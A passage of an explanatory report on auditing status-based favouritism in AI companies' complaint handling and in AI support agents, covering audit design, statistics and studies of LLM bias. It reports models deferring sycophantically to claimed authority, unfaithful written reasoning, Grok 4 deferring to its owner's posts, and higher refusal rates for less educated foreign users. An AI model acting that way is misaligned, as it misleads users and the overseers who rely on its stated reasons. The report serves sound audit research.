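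Staff can also look up invented people, and a television presenter who does not appear anywhere online looks like a fraud. Carnes and Holbein avoided this problem in their experiments with legislators by working with a North Carolina voter named Joey. His job included both washing dishes and human resources, so he was telling the truth whether he introduced himself as "a dishwasher" or "an HR professional".

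Kalla and Broockman's senders were real donors who had agreed to let the organisation mention their donations. A consumer group could test AI companies in the same way by recruiting doctors, broadcasters and company directors who have genuine complaints, then choosing at random which of them mention their position. This design could also cover ban appeals, because the volunteers for that test would already have lost their accounts.

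Matched complaints work only for people whose names staff do not recognise. A film star cannot hide who she is, and an auditor who pretended to be her would be impersonating a real person. Outside audits can therefore measure the advantage of being moderately prominent, but not of being very famous.

### Fixing the outcomes and handling the replies

The auditor should decide what counts as a good response before sending anything. Otherwise she can search through many measures afterwards and report the one that shows a gap. Before looking at their results, Kalla and Broockman ranked the people a group might meet, from the member of Congress down to a junior local employee. A similar ranking for an AI developer could be:

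1. A correct remedy
2. A reply from a person who can decide the case
3. A relevant reply from anyone else, including an AI agent
4. An automatic acknowledgement or irrelevant reply
5. No reply

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a person or an AI agent wrote a reply. Following up to ask whether a human has reviewed the case would help, if every sender asks in the same words and at the same point.

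Auditors should also check remedies from accounts other than the complainant's. Harlan and colleagues warn that platforms sometimes hide a reported image only from the person who reported it. An auditor who checks from that person's account would record a removal although everyone else can still see the image. Auditors should likewise use several accounts to test whether a chatbot still makes a false statement after a complaint.

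In the studies of officials, researchers mostly waited two or three weeks for an answer. That may be too short for AI companies, given that one Claude customer was still waiting to hear from a person after a month. A limit of 60 days would capture more late replies. Complaints without an answer by then should stay in the analysis as unanswered.

Both complaints in a pair should go out on the same day, in random order, so that a backlog affects the two groups equally. Spreading the pairs over several weeks makes the audit harder to notice. Follow-ups need a fixed schedule because a second message may change the response time, as Anthropic warns. Kalla and Broockman's partner organisation sent only one reminder, on the fourth working day.

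Support staff will ask questions, and an auditor who gives more helpful answers for some senders than for others can create a gap between them. The organisation prepared standard answers in advance. An employee who did not know whether an office had heard about the donations answered any new questions from that office. Support staff at an AI company are likely to ask for account details, screenshots and the text of the conversation, so the auditor should have these ready for every complaint.

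Before anyone scores the replies, an assistant should remove names, titles and references to the sender's work. Two people then score each reply independently and resolve their disagreements before learning which group the reply belongs to.

For the main analysis, the auditor subtracts the success rate of ordinary senders from that of high-status senders and calculates a confidence interval for the difference. Every complaint stays in the group it was randomly assigned to, even if a volunteer forgot to mention her job. To see whether chance could explain the result, the auditor can use a computer to randomly reassign the labels within pairs thousands of times and count how often a gap at least as large appears.

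Testing several outcomes raises the risk of a false positive. Kalla and Broockman made five comparisons, so a strict correction lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.01. Their two main findings, with p-values of 0.006 and 0.005, are still significant at that threshold.

### How many complaints to send

The number depends on the success rate among ordinary senders and on the smallest gap worth detecting. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size if it exists, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For two equal groups, a standard formula gives the number of complaints in each:

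n = [1.960 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate for ordinary senders, p₂ is the rate for high-status senders and p̄ is the average of the two. The number 1.960 comes from the 5% risk and 0.842 from the 80% power.

Suppose a company answers 50% of ordinary complaints, and the auditor wants to detect a rate of 60% for high-status senders. Then p̄ is 0.55, the expression in square brackets is about 1.968, and its square is 3.875. Dividing by 0.1² gives about 388 complaints in each group, or 776 in all. A gap of that size is plausible, because on the logistic slope from the airline data, having a hundred times as many followers would raise the chance of a reply from 46% to about 56%.

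| Gap to detect | Ordinary | High-status | Complaints per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a chief of staff or member, as in Kalla and Broockman | 2.4% | 12.5% | 105 |
| Doubling of Anthropic's overturn rate in early 2026 | 10.6% | 21.2% | 186 |
| Ten points in the rate of replies | 50% | 60% | 388 |
| Doubling of Anthropic's overturn rate in late 2025 | 3.3% | 6.6% | 677 |
| Replies by race, as in Butler and Broockman | 55.3% | 60.5% | 1,414 |

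The two rows for Anthropic use overturn rates calculated from its published ban and appeal counts. A test of ban appeals would need 1,354 banned volunteers at the lower rate and 372 at the higher one. An auditor should therefore use the latest rate and recruit extra volunteers in case it falls.

Butler and Broockman sent six versions of their email, each to about 810 legislators. A test of that size has only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting a true gap of five points. A later study did not find the same Black-white gap, which is unsurprising even if legislators had not changed.

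These numbers are large enough only if each complaint is an independent test. If one volunteer sends several complaints, or one employee handles several together, the auditor needs more of them. The usual correction multiplies the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of complaints in each cluster and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If each volunteer sends five complaints and ρ is 0.2, the multiplier is 1.8, and 388 complaints per group becomes about 700. If ρ is 1, as it nearly was for the batches on X, the auditor learns no more from five complaints than from one.

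A finding of "no significant difference" should also be reported with its confidence interval. With 388 complaints per group and reply rates near 50%, the interval for the difference extends about seven percentage points in each direction. Even exactly equal reply rates would therefore be compatible with a five-point advantage for well-known people. A company could not cite that result as proof of equal treatment, though it would be good evidence against a 20-point gap.

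### Deception, reviewers' time and legal risk

Butler and Broockman accepted some deception because they could not randomly assign a race to real people. They limited it by asking a routine question and keeping the legislators' responses anonymous. Naming the legislators could also have misled readers, because each legislator saw only one version of the email and nobody could know how that person would have treated the other sender. For the same reason, an auditor should not publish the name of a support agent who ignores one complaint or give it to the employer.

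Using truthful volunteers removes most of the deception, but staff still do not know that they are in an experiment. An ethics board should review the plan. Afterwards, the auditor can tell the company about the test and report every genuine fault she found. Some companies might agree in advance to an audit at an unspecified time, provided that only a few senior people outside the support team know about it.

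Audits also use time that staff could spend on other people. At ten minutes each, 776 complaints would take about 130 hours. That many complaints would equal only 0.2% of the ban appeals Anthropic received in the first half of 2026, but they would be a greater burden on smaller teams. Complaints about real faults waste less time because the company would want to know about those faults anyway. Making up an emergency is never acceptable, because a reviewer who investigates an invented suicide threat may reach a real one too late.

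Short messages help as well. The median reply to Butler and Broockman's emails was about 49 words. Li and colleagues chose a platform without volunteer moderators and submitted only 50 reports. To protect the public, they used facial-recognition software to check that the women in their generated images did not resemble real people. Each image got about eight views on average.

Opening accounts under invented names often breaks a company's terms of service. OpenAI also says it may act against people who misuse its complaints process. An auditor could lose her accounts, including ones she needs for other research, so she should keep the test separate from her normal work. Volunteers who use their own accounts and tell the truth have a much stronger defence, but before they agree to take part, they should know that the company might still object.

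US law offers some protection against prosecution. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court concluded that researchers would not be committing a crime under the main federal anti-hacking law if they opened fictitious accounts on job websites to look for discrimination, even if this broke the sites' terms of service. The decision does not stop a company from closing accounts or suing for breach of contract, and other countries have different laws. HackerOne's standard promise of legal protection for AI research may not cover a test of how support staff treat customers.

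Legal notices carry an additional risk because a copyright complaint is a signed legal statement. Li and colleagues submitted theirs under invented names with randomly generated addresses. An auditor testing a legal channel should consult a lawyer first and use real people with valid claims.

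## Testing complaint records from inside the company

A company's own case files cover very famous people and ban appeals, which are hard to test from outside. But fame was not randomly assigned in those files, so prominent people may have more serious complaints or better evidence than everyone else. An investigator has to adjust for such differences and look for complaints that never reached the files.

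### What to record

Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, already makes firms keep records suited to this purpose. Under its *IDR data reporting handbook* (2023), firms submit data every six months, with one row for each complaint. A complaint keeps the same identifier if it stays open or the firm reopens it. The fields listed in Mondaq's *Complaints data reporting to ASIC* include the type of complainant, how the complaint arrived, its dates, its outcome and any money paid. A test for a status gap needs more detail than these fields provide.

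| Field | Why the investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Permanent case number | To link repeated and reopened complaints |
| Route of arrival, such as a form, a viral post, a journalist or an employee | To compare published channels with informal routes |
| Any employee who intervened, when, at whose request and with what connection to the complainant | To find cases that skipped the queue |
| Severity, urgency, evidence and number of people affected, and whether the rater could see the sender's name | To compare like with like |
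| Time of arrival, first human reading, decision and remedy | To find the stage at which delays occur |
| Who decided, and which exceptions they could apply | To measure access to full authority |
| Original decision and the evidence for it | To let someone else judge the case again |
| Outcome, reason and remedy, with a separate code for cases closed unread | To distinguish a refusal from neglect |

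### Defining status without a new list of important people

The records also need a measure of status. It is safer to measure this after the complaints have been handled, because a "VIP" field in the support system would show staff whom to favour. An outside researcher can draw a sample of cases, look up the complainants and apply a written rule, such as at least 100,000 followers or a national public office. The researcher then tells the analysts only the case numbers and whether each complainant met the rule, and deletes her notes.

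The rule for deciding who counts as prominent should use facts from before the complaint. Some people become well known because of their complaint, and counting them as prominent would confuse the effect of prior fame with the effect of publicity about the complaint. Fame, spending and connections to staff need separate codes, because a company might favour its largest customers and ignore celebrities.

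A company can also test whether its responses change when a customer's status does. In the US military hospitals, Schwab and Singh found that doctors put more effort into patients who had recently been promoted to a rank than into patients about to be promoted to it. A company could compare how it handled complaints sent just before and just after customers bought a more expensive plan. This works best when the timing of the upgrade is unrelated to the complaint, because customers may upgrade when they have a serious problem.

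### The severity-adjusted gap

Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports of harmful answers from ordinary users and 100 from prominent ones. Its records show how many reports it replied to within two days.

| | Severe reports answered | Mild reports answered | All reports answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 90 of 100 (90%) | 270 of 900 (30%) | 360 of 1,000 (36%) |
| Prominent users | 57 of 60 (95%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 85 of 100 (85%) |

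The raw gap is 85% minus 36%, or 49 percentage points. Some of it is justified, because 60% of the prominent users' reports were severe, compared with 10% of the others. To remove that difference, the investigator calculates how many of the prominent users' reports the company would have answered if only 10% had been severe:

0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 70% = 72.5%

Severity-adjusted gap = 72.5% − 36% = 36.5 points

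Severity therefore explains 12.5 points of the raw gap. The rest is the status gap, if severity is the only relevant difference between the groups. If the company had treated ordinary users like prominent ones, it would have answered 725 of their reports within two days instead of 360.

The size of the gap depends on the choice of weights. If 60% of the ordinary reports had been severe, the company would have answered 66% of them, and the gap would be only 19 points. This gap and the larger one are both correct. The larger one measures what ordinary users lose, given the reports they actually send, and the smaller one measures what prominent users gain. Because a company could publish only the smaller one to look fair, it should also publish the gap at each level of severity, which is 5 points for severe reports and 40 for mild ones.

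The small number of prominent users also makes the estimate imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 36.5-point gap runs from about 23 to 50 points, and the 5-point gap among severe reports could easily be due to chance.

A test of speed alone can miss unequal results. The Washington Times (2026) describes an analysis of 1.27 million complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which forwards complaints to the financial firms concerned. By 2022, the predicted chance of a timely response was 99.1% for military service members and 99.4% for the general public. Because nearly everyone got a timely response, the rates could differ little between groups. But Haendler and Heimer (2021), in *The Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance*, found that complaints to the same agency from low-income and African American postcodes were 30% less likely to result in any money for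 the consumer.

### Severity scores and missing evidence

The adjustment fails if staff rate prominent people's complaints as more severe than they are. Suppose raters who can't see the names downgrade 40 of the 60 severe reports from prominent users to mild, and the company had answered 38 of them within two days. Prominent users then have 80 mild reports, and the company answered 66 of these (82.5%) within two days. If the ordinary users' ratings stay the same, the adjusted gap rises from 36.5 to about 48 percentage points, almost as large as the raw gap.

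Statisticians call this included-variable bias. In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) show its effect in records of 2.2 million police stops in New York. They estimated each person's chance of carrying a weapon, then compared how often police searched people of different races with the same estimated chance. The racial gap was much larger than in a standard analysis that adjusted for everything the police had recorded.

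Meta's algorithm for choosing posts for extra review could mislead an investigator in the same way, because it gives heavy weight to the sensitivity of the account. If she used its score to measure urgency, the preference she was looking for would look like a response to urgency.

Leaving out a relevant factor can cause the opposite error. *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* (2025) analyses nearly two million complaints to the US agency and finds that people with higher incomes and more education were more likely to ask explicitly for a refund and attach documents, which made firms more responsive. If an AI company's files don't record who attached screenshots, an analyst could mistake a response to better evidence for favouritism.

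The investigator can calculate how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain the gap. Suppose the company answers 90% of mild reports with screenshots and 20% of those without, regardless of who sends them. Screenshots would explain the whole gap among mild reports only if about 71% of prominent users and 14% of ordinary users had attached them. The investigator could check a few dozen files to see whether that is plausible.

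Even if screenshots explain the gap, the company may still be at fault. If its form never asks for them, only people with experience or good advice will know to send them. The investigator should therefore report the gap both with and without adjusting for screenshots.

### Cases that are still open

Average response times that cover only closed cases can make the worse-served group appear to get faster service. Suppose a company answers 90 of 100 appeals from prominent users, after an average of eight days, and 40 of 100 from ordinary users, after an average of five days. The average is lower for ordinary users, although 60 of their appeals are still open.

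Survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, avoids this mistake. It counts each open case for as long as anyone has been able to observe it. Suppose the company has 100 appeals on file:

1. It answered 20 in their first week, so 80% waited longer than a week.
2. Another 30 are exactly one week old and still open. Nobody knows what will happen to them in their second week, so they drop out of the calculation at this point.
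3. Of the remaining 50, it answered 10 in their second week, so 80% of these kept waiting.

The estimated chance of waiting more than two weeks is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Averaging only the closed cases would make it look as if everyone gets an answer within two weeks. The estimate holds only if newer appeals move as fast as older ones did. If a backlog is growing, the investigator should compare appeals that arrived in the same month.

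The records must also distinguish complaints that were answered from those closed without an answer. ASIC counts a complaint as closed only once the firm has given the complainant a response, a resolution, or an explanation or apology. Coding posts that timed out of Meta's content-based queue as "penalty upheld" would count unreviewed cases as decisions.

### Complaints that are missing from the files

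Cases that employees settle informally may never enter the records. Suppose a company wrongly bans 50 prominent users. Thirty of them contact an employee and get their accounts back with no record of an appeal. The other 20 use the appeal form, and two succeed. If ordinary users also win 10% of their appeals, the records show no gap, but 64% of the prominent users have recovered their accounts.

To find these cases, the investigator should start by listing every account the company restored, every refund it paid and every name it blocked its model from mentioning, then look for a complaint that matches each one. Some remedies with no matching complaint will be corrections the company made on its own initiative, as OpenAI apparently did after its fault in June 2026. For the rest, she should ask whoever made the change to explain it.

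Engadget's *Meta reportedly fired staff for hijacking Facebook and Instagram accounts* describes "Oops", an internal Meta tool that recorded some informal requests to recover accounts and prompted workers to say where each request had come from. It was meant for rare cases, such as public figures and employees' relatives, but its use reportedly rose from about 22,000 tasks in 2017 to 50,270 in 2020. Some workers allegedly took bribes to use it. A log like this could show who benefits from contacts inside the company, although a worker who takes a bribe will probably lie about the source.

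People who never complain are harder to find, but when a company discovers a fault, it can often identify everyone affected and check how many of them complained. Suppose a faulty classifier wrongly bans 1,000 ordinary users and 100 prominent ones, and 40 people in each group appeal. If the company grants half the appeals in each group, the overturn rates are equal, but 20% of the prominent users get their accounts back, compared with 2% of the ordinary users.

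*Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) uses the same idea to study complaints about heat and hot water in New York. It compares buildings in similar physical condition and finds that tenants' socioeconomic status and language proficiency affected whether they complained.

If nobody knows how many people a fault has affected, repeated reports can help. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied reports of problems such as fallen trees. The first report shows that the problem exists, and the speed at which more reports arrive indicates how readily people in the area report things:

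Reporting rate = number of later reports ÷ total time observed after the first report

If 10 problems receive 20 further reports over 10 days each, the rate is 20 ÷ 100, or 0.2 reports per problem per day. The expected delay before someone reports a new problem is then 1 ÷ 0.2, or five days. Liu and colleagues found that people in downtown Manhattan reported comparable problems at three times the rate of people in Queens.

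An AI company could compare how quickly different groups of customers report the same product fault. The method assumes reports arrive independently, so it would mislead if a viral post prompted hundreds of people to complain at once. It also can't help with a harm that only one person sees, such as a dangerous answer in a private conversation.

### Why overturn rates differ

Overturn rates alone don't show whether reviewers favour prominent users. A company might grant 30% of appeals from prominent users and 10% from ordinary ones because its software made more mistakes about prominent users, for example after hostile strangers reported them in large numbers. A fair reviewer would then reverse more of their bans. Equal overturn rates could also result from favouritism, if prominent users had weaker cases but won just as often.

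Checking what happens after the appeal helps, but it can mislead. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) gives the example of a bank that lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. In one group of borrowers 71% repay, and in another 64% do. The first group's rate is higher because it includes more people who are well above the threshold, but it looks as if the bank demands more from them. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) finds that the same problem probably distorted results from 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina.

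Gaebler and Goel prove that combining the two comparisons gives a much stronger test. For bans, the test would compare how often each group wins its appeals and what share of its restored accounts then follow the rules. Suppose prominent users win more often, and 15% of their restored accounts break the rules again within six months, compared with 5% for ordinary users. Both comparisons would then suggest that reviewers hold prominent users to a lower standard. If prominent users' restored accounts broke the rules less often than ordinary users' did, the comparisons would conflict and the test would be inconclusive.

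The proof works only if the share of appeals that come from prominent users either only rises or only falls as appeals look more likely to be justified. This condition can fail if one group's appeals are much easier to judge, which is plausible when prominent people's work is public. Gaebler and Goel found that it held approximately in data on lending, law schools, bail and policing, but they did not study appeals to companies. The company must also enforce its rules equally on restored accounts, because overlooking a celebrity's later violations would make her appear to have followed the rules.

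### Blind re-review of a random sample

A more direct test is to have other people decide the same cases without knowing who sent them or what the company decided. Suppose the investigator draws 200 appeals at random from prominent users and 200 from ordinary users, and finds that the company granted 60 of the prominent users' appeals and 20 of the ordinary users'. The investigator can use the blind reviewers' decisions to distinguish between three explanations for the difference.

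| Explanation | Prominent users' appeals granted by blind reviewers | Ordinary users' appeals granted by blind reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| The company wrongly banned prominent users more often | 60 | 20 |
| Staff were too lenient with prominent users | 20 | 20 |
| Staff were too strict with ordinary users | 60 | 60 |

The appeal process failed only if staff were too lenient with prominent users or too strict with ordinary ones. In the first case, the company should stop making exceptions for prominent users, and in the second, it should restore the accounts of about 40 of the 200 ordinary users.

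Totals can hide mistakes that cancel out, so the investigator should compare the decisions case by case. A company that wrongly granted 20 appeals and wrongly refused 20 others would have the same total of granted appeals as if it had decided every case correctly.

The blind reviewers need equally complete files for both groups. If staff pulled extra logs for well-known customers, someone should pull the same logs for the rest before the review begins. Details other than names can also reveal who someone is. Asking the reviewers to guess which appellants are prominent will show how well the blinding worked. If they guess right far more often than chance, the test is weaker.

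Blind reviewers can make mistakes too, so two people should judge each case to show how often they disagree. But if reviewers are slightly too strict with everyone, their judgments can still reveal a difference in how the company treated the two groups.

Random re-review can miss errors, as it did at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over benefits. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, studied nearly 600,000 of the Board's cases. For almost 15 years, staff attorneys checked a random 5% to 10% of draft decisions. The Board reported accuracy of 91% to 95%, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019). Yet when veterans appealed decisions that these attorneys had passed as free of errors, nearly three-quarters came back to the Board.

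People who appeal probably have stronger cases than average, so this does not mean that three-quarters of all the decisions were wrong. But the attorneys used a very forgiving standard. According to *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), they looked only for "undebatable" errors, while the court often sent cases back because the Board had explained its findings poorly. An AI company that counted only undebatable errors would miss most favouritism, which is most likely in doubtful cases. Its reviewers should decide each case from scratch instead of asking whether the first decision was defensible.

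The investigator should sample prominent appellants separately from the rest. The Board checked about 164 cases a month of one type, enough to estimate accuracy to within about five percentage points. But if one in 1,000 appellants is prominent, a simple random sample of that size will usually contain none of them. With 164 cases from each group and accuracy near 90%, she could measure the difference in accuracy between the groups to within about 6.5 points.

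### What an auditor should demand to see

Companies can choose flattering figures, so an auditor should ask for the records and methods behind them:

- Every complaint received in the period, including open, reopened and abandoned ones, with permanent case numbers
- Every restored account, refund and correction, whether or not a complaint is on file
- Logs of employee requests and any tool that lets staff skip the queue
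- The rules for routing and severity scores, with the date of each change
- The written method for every published figure, and the raw data needed to recalculate it
- Response times and outcomes for each group at each level of severity, with the number of cases
- Wrongly granted and wrongly refused appeals in each group, from a blind re-review

The auditor should draw the random sample herself, because a company that chooses the cases can leave out embarrassing ones. She also needs to see the written method before the results. GAO could not verify the Board's accuracy rates for two of four years, because the Board had lost the original data and had no written procedure for calculating them.

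Privacy is a legitimate concern, since complaint files may contain intimate conversations and identity documents. The Oversight Board thought Meta could address similar concerns about outside audits by anonymising and combining data. Combined data would suit a public report, but the auditor needs to see individual cases, which she could read on the company's premises with the names removed. If the company gives her only totals, she has to trust its classification of who was prominent, which complaints were severe and which cases to include.

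## Testing whether AI systems treat users differently by status

An AI support agent is easier to test than a human support team because an investigator can send it the same complaint twice, in separate conversations, and change only the details that suggest who wrote it. Unless the company has given the model a memory, the first copy cannot affect its answer to the second. Randomized audits of human staff can't make this direct comparison because they have to use different complaints for the two senders.

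An investigator might ask a model the same question about a disputed charge, beginning one message with "I'm a cleaner" and another with "I'm a government minister". The investigator then compares the accuracy, tone and advice of the answers, and whether the model refuses to help.

A test that counts only refusals can miss other differences in how a model treats users. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and LLaMA for career advice while changing the user's stated age, gender or nationality. Neither model refused some groups more than others, but features of the answers such as politeness and hedging differed between groups. Most tests of this kind concern traits such as age or gender, not status. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), for example, covers 804 pairings of an everyday activity with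 race, gender identity or political ideology.

A model can also answer the same message differently each time, so the investigator should resend some messages unchanged. If replacing "cleaner" with "minister" changes 5% of decisions, and resending an identical message changes 4%, most of the changes probably have nothing to do with the job.

### Three kinds of status cue

Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, sort the cues in a user's message into three types.

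| Cue | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Name or other surface marker | An aristocratic surname | Names also suggest ethnicity and sex |
| Writing style | Formal vocabulary and correct grammar | Rewriting a message can change its facts |
| Stated identity | "I'm VP of Strategy at a consulting firm" | The job may be relevant to the request |

An investigator can change a name or stated identity and keep the rest of the message word for word. Changing the writing style alters the wording itself, so the investigator can only try to keep the meaning the same. Stated identity gives the model the clearest information, but explicitly mentioning a trait such as race can trigger safeguards that hide the behavior under test. If an assistant remembers past conversations, a cue that a user gives once can also affect later answers.

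The status cues should resemble what real people write. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Reddit posts from communities about poverty and frugality with posts from communities about hobbies such as golf and sailing. The first group averaged 7.04 school grades on a common scale of reading difficulty, and the second averaged 7.18. When the researchers told four language models the writer's social class and asked them to continue the posts, the models exaggerated some of the real differences, such as word length. Investigators who ask a model to write test messages "like a poor person" may therefore be testing responses to a caricature.

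### Early results and the Chilean study

In 2024, Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term "first-person fairness" to describe whether a chatbot treats its own users equally. They changed only the user's name in requests to ChatGPT and found no difference in the overall quality of its responses. Fewer than 1% of the differences linked to names reflected a harmful stereotype.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara found a larger problem the same year, when they added short user biographies to factual questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 were less accurate when the user seemed less educated or not fluent in English. Claude 3 Opus refused about 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a biography. Later studies used different questions and cues, so they don't show whether newer models still have that gap.

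Abeliuk and colleagues tested the effect of class in Chile, where earlier research had measured the social standing of surnames. They used 30 high-status surnames, such as Errázuriz and Edwards, and 29 low-status ones, many of them from the indigenous Mapuche people. They paired each surname with one woman's first name and one man's, making 118 profiles. The high-status first names were Agustina and Agustín, and the low-status ones were Nayareth and Byron.

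For each profile, the researchers asked for advice in Spanish, with three questions on each of nine subjects, including health, law, travel and employment. Each message consisted of "My name is", the full name and the question. The researchers sent every message to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, then measured features of the answers such as sentence structure, hedging and positive tone. Other AI models, which were not given the names, scored how technical and how helpful the answers were.

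Across all nine subjects, the differences were small and mostly not statistically significant. The largest and most consistent ones concerned employment, where users asked how to get promoted, do well in an interview or write a CV. The study reports them as Cohen's d, which expresses a difference relative to how much the scores vary:

d = (average for high-status names − average for low-status names) ÷ standard deviation

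GPT-4o mini's employment advice was more positive in tone for high-status names, with an effect size (d) of 0.48. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The difference would be about this large if 62% of the answers to high-status users and 38% of the answers to low-status users were positive and the rest were neutral.

GPT-4o mini also gave high-status users answers with more complex sentences (d = 0.33) and higher helpfulness scores (d = 0.26). Low-status users got more hedges, such as "perhaps" (d = −0.23), and more emphatic words, such as "definitely" (d = −0.27). Advice to high-status users featured words such as "network", while low-status users got more warm but vague words such as "exceptional". Abeliuk and colleagues call this tone patronizing. The difference in sentence complexity was larger among men (d = 0.69) and not significant among women.

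The pattern did not hold for the other models. Qwen-2.5 was more positive toward low-status users (d = −0.37). Qwen-3.6, a newer and larger model, showed no significant difference in tone, hedging or emphasis, though its sentences were somewhat more complex for high-status users. A company can't assume that a result for one model applies to another, or even to a later version of the same model.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The study made about 100 comparisons for each model, of which about five would look significant at the 5% level even if names had no effect. The difference in tone is probably too large to be due to chance, but the difference in helpfulness could be.

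The small number of first names is a bigger weakness. Every low-status man was called Byron and every high-status man Agustín, so the model may have responded to something about those names other than status. Many of the surnames also signal ethnicity. The study shows that GPT-4o mini responded to the names, but not how much of the response was due to status.

Models' advice may vary more with a user's identity than their factual answers do. Abeliuk and colleagues cite work by Sorokovikova and colleagues that found bias in models' salary negotiation advice but not in their answers to a standard knowledge test. A test for status gaps should therefore include open-ended requests, such as "What should I do about this charge?", as well as questions with one right answer.

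### When users claim authority

A complainant may also claim authority to win an argument with the model. Researchers usually study this as part of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small open models multiple-choice questions together with the user's opinion, which was always wrong. On average, the models agreed with it 63.7% of the time. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert changed agreement by at most 4.4% in any model. The models' internal activity also looked much the same whichever the user claimed to be.

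Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, got a very different result with medical exam questions. They told three small models that someone thought a wrong answer was right, and varied that person's rank from first-year medical student to board-certified physician. The student's opinion had almost no effect, but the physician's opinion reduced accuracy from roughly 60% with no opinion given to 15% in Llama, 29% in Qwen and 34% in Gemma.

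Joswin and colleagues offer three explanations for the difference. They used recognised professional ranks instead of descriptions of skill, matched the expert to the subject, and attributed the opinion to a third person instead of the user. All three are plausible, but the two experiments differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which matters. Wang and colleagues also had at least some users call themselves professors, which is a recognised rank.

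The third explanation matters most for complaints, because a complainant who writes "I'm a doctor" is making a claim about herself. The physician experiment doesn't show that a model would defer to her. A better test would independently vary whether the prompt gives a title or describes a skill, whether the field is relevant, and whether the opinion is the user's own or someone else's, giving eight versions of each question.

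Joswin and colleagues also found that a model's written reasoning may not show why it changed its answer. In one case, Gemma reasoned correctly about a diabetic patient with and without the physician's hint, but with the hint it chose an option that contradicted its reasoning. A company that reads only its complaint agent's stated reasons could miss a similar effect of status.

### When deference is reasonable

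Some deference to users is sensible. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models change their answers because they treat claims in a conversation as evidence, and that sycophancy results from giving the user's unsupported claim too much weight. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, which are much newer than the models in the other two studies.

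All four models were more likely to accept a wrong answer from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than from the user. They also followed a source more often if the prompt described it as having a better track record. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the models were trying to please the user by telling the models, in some trials, that only an independent grader would see the answer. The user's opinion had about the same effect as before. In this test at least, the models seem to have overrated the claim rather than flattered the person who made it.

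A short calculation shows how much a source's reliability should matter. Suppose a model is 80% sure that a charge is correct, and a user insists it is wrong. If people like this user are right 60% of the time in such disputes, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the odds that the charge is wrong become:

(0.2 ÷ 0.8) × (0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.375, or a probability of 27%

The model should keep its answer. If the user is an accountant and accountants are right 90% of the time, the probability that the model is wrong rises to 69%, so it should change its answer. But if only half the people who claim to be accountants really are, users who make the claim are right 75% of the time on average. The probability that the model is wrong is then 43%, so it should ask for evidence. Being famous does not make a user more likely to be right about a charge, so the model should give a celebrity's claim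 the same weight as anyone else's.

Training a model to ignore users' claims would also lead it to reject correct ones. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But it also adopted a credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, although the suggestion was correct in half of the questions. An agent like this might treat famous and unknown customers alike by rejecting good evidence from both. A status test should therefore include complaints in which the customer gives good evidence that the agent's first answer was wrong.

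### What developers tell their models about identity

Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, acknowledges that Claude usually can't verify who is writing. It advises Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best across all of them. Claude may give more detail about maximum medicine doses if it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, but it should remember that people sometimes pretend to be doctors to get around its safeguards. Claude should also be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic.

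OpenAI's Model Spec gives more authority to the developer who builds a product on the model than to the product's users. Claiming to be the developer doesn't give a user that authority. Under the Spec, models also shouldn't change the facts in an answer because of how a user phrases the question, or change their position just to agree with the user.

Neither document sets out rules for complaints from prominent people, but the same principles suggest when a stated profession should matter.

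| Request | What a profession may change | What it should not change |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum dose of a medicine | How technical and detailed the answer is | The dose |
| A dispute about a fact | How much weight the user's opinion gets, if the field is relevant | The need for evidence |
| An appeal against a ban | Whether there is an innocent explanation for the flagged activity | The standard for breaking the rules |
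| A refund | Nothing, in most cases | The amount |

A security researcher's job may explain why she asked Claude about malicious software. An unknown hobbyist who can show the same kind of work should get the same treatment.

Models can also defer to someone who is not in the conversation. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. Changing the user's identity would not reveal this, because the deference to Musk did not depend on who was asking. An investigator would instead have to compare how the model responds to complaints involving the company's owner and to similar complaints involving someone else.

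### AI agents that decide complaints

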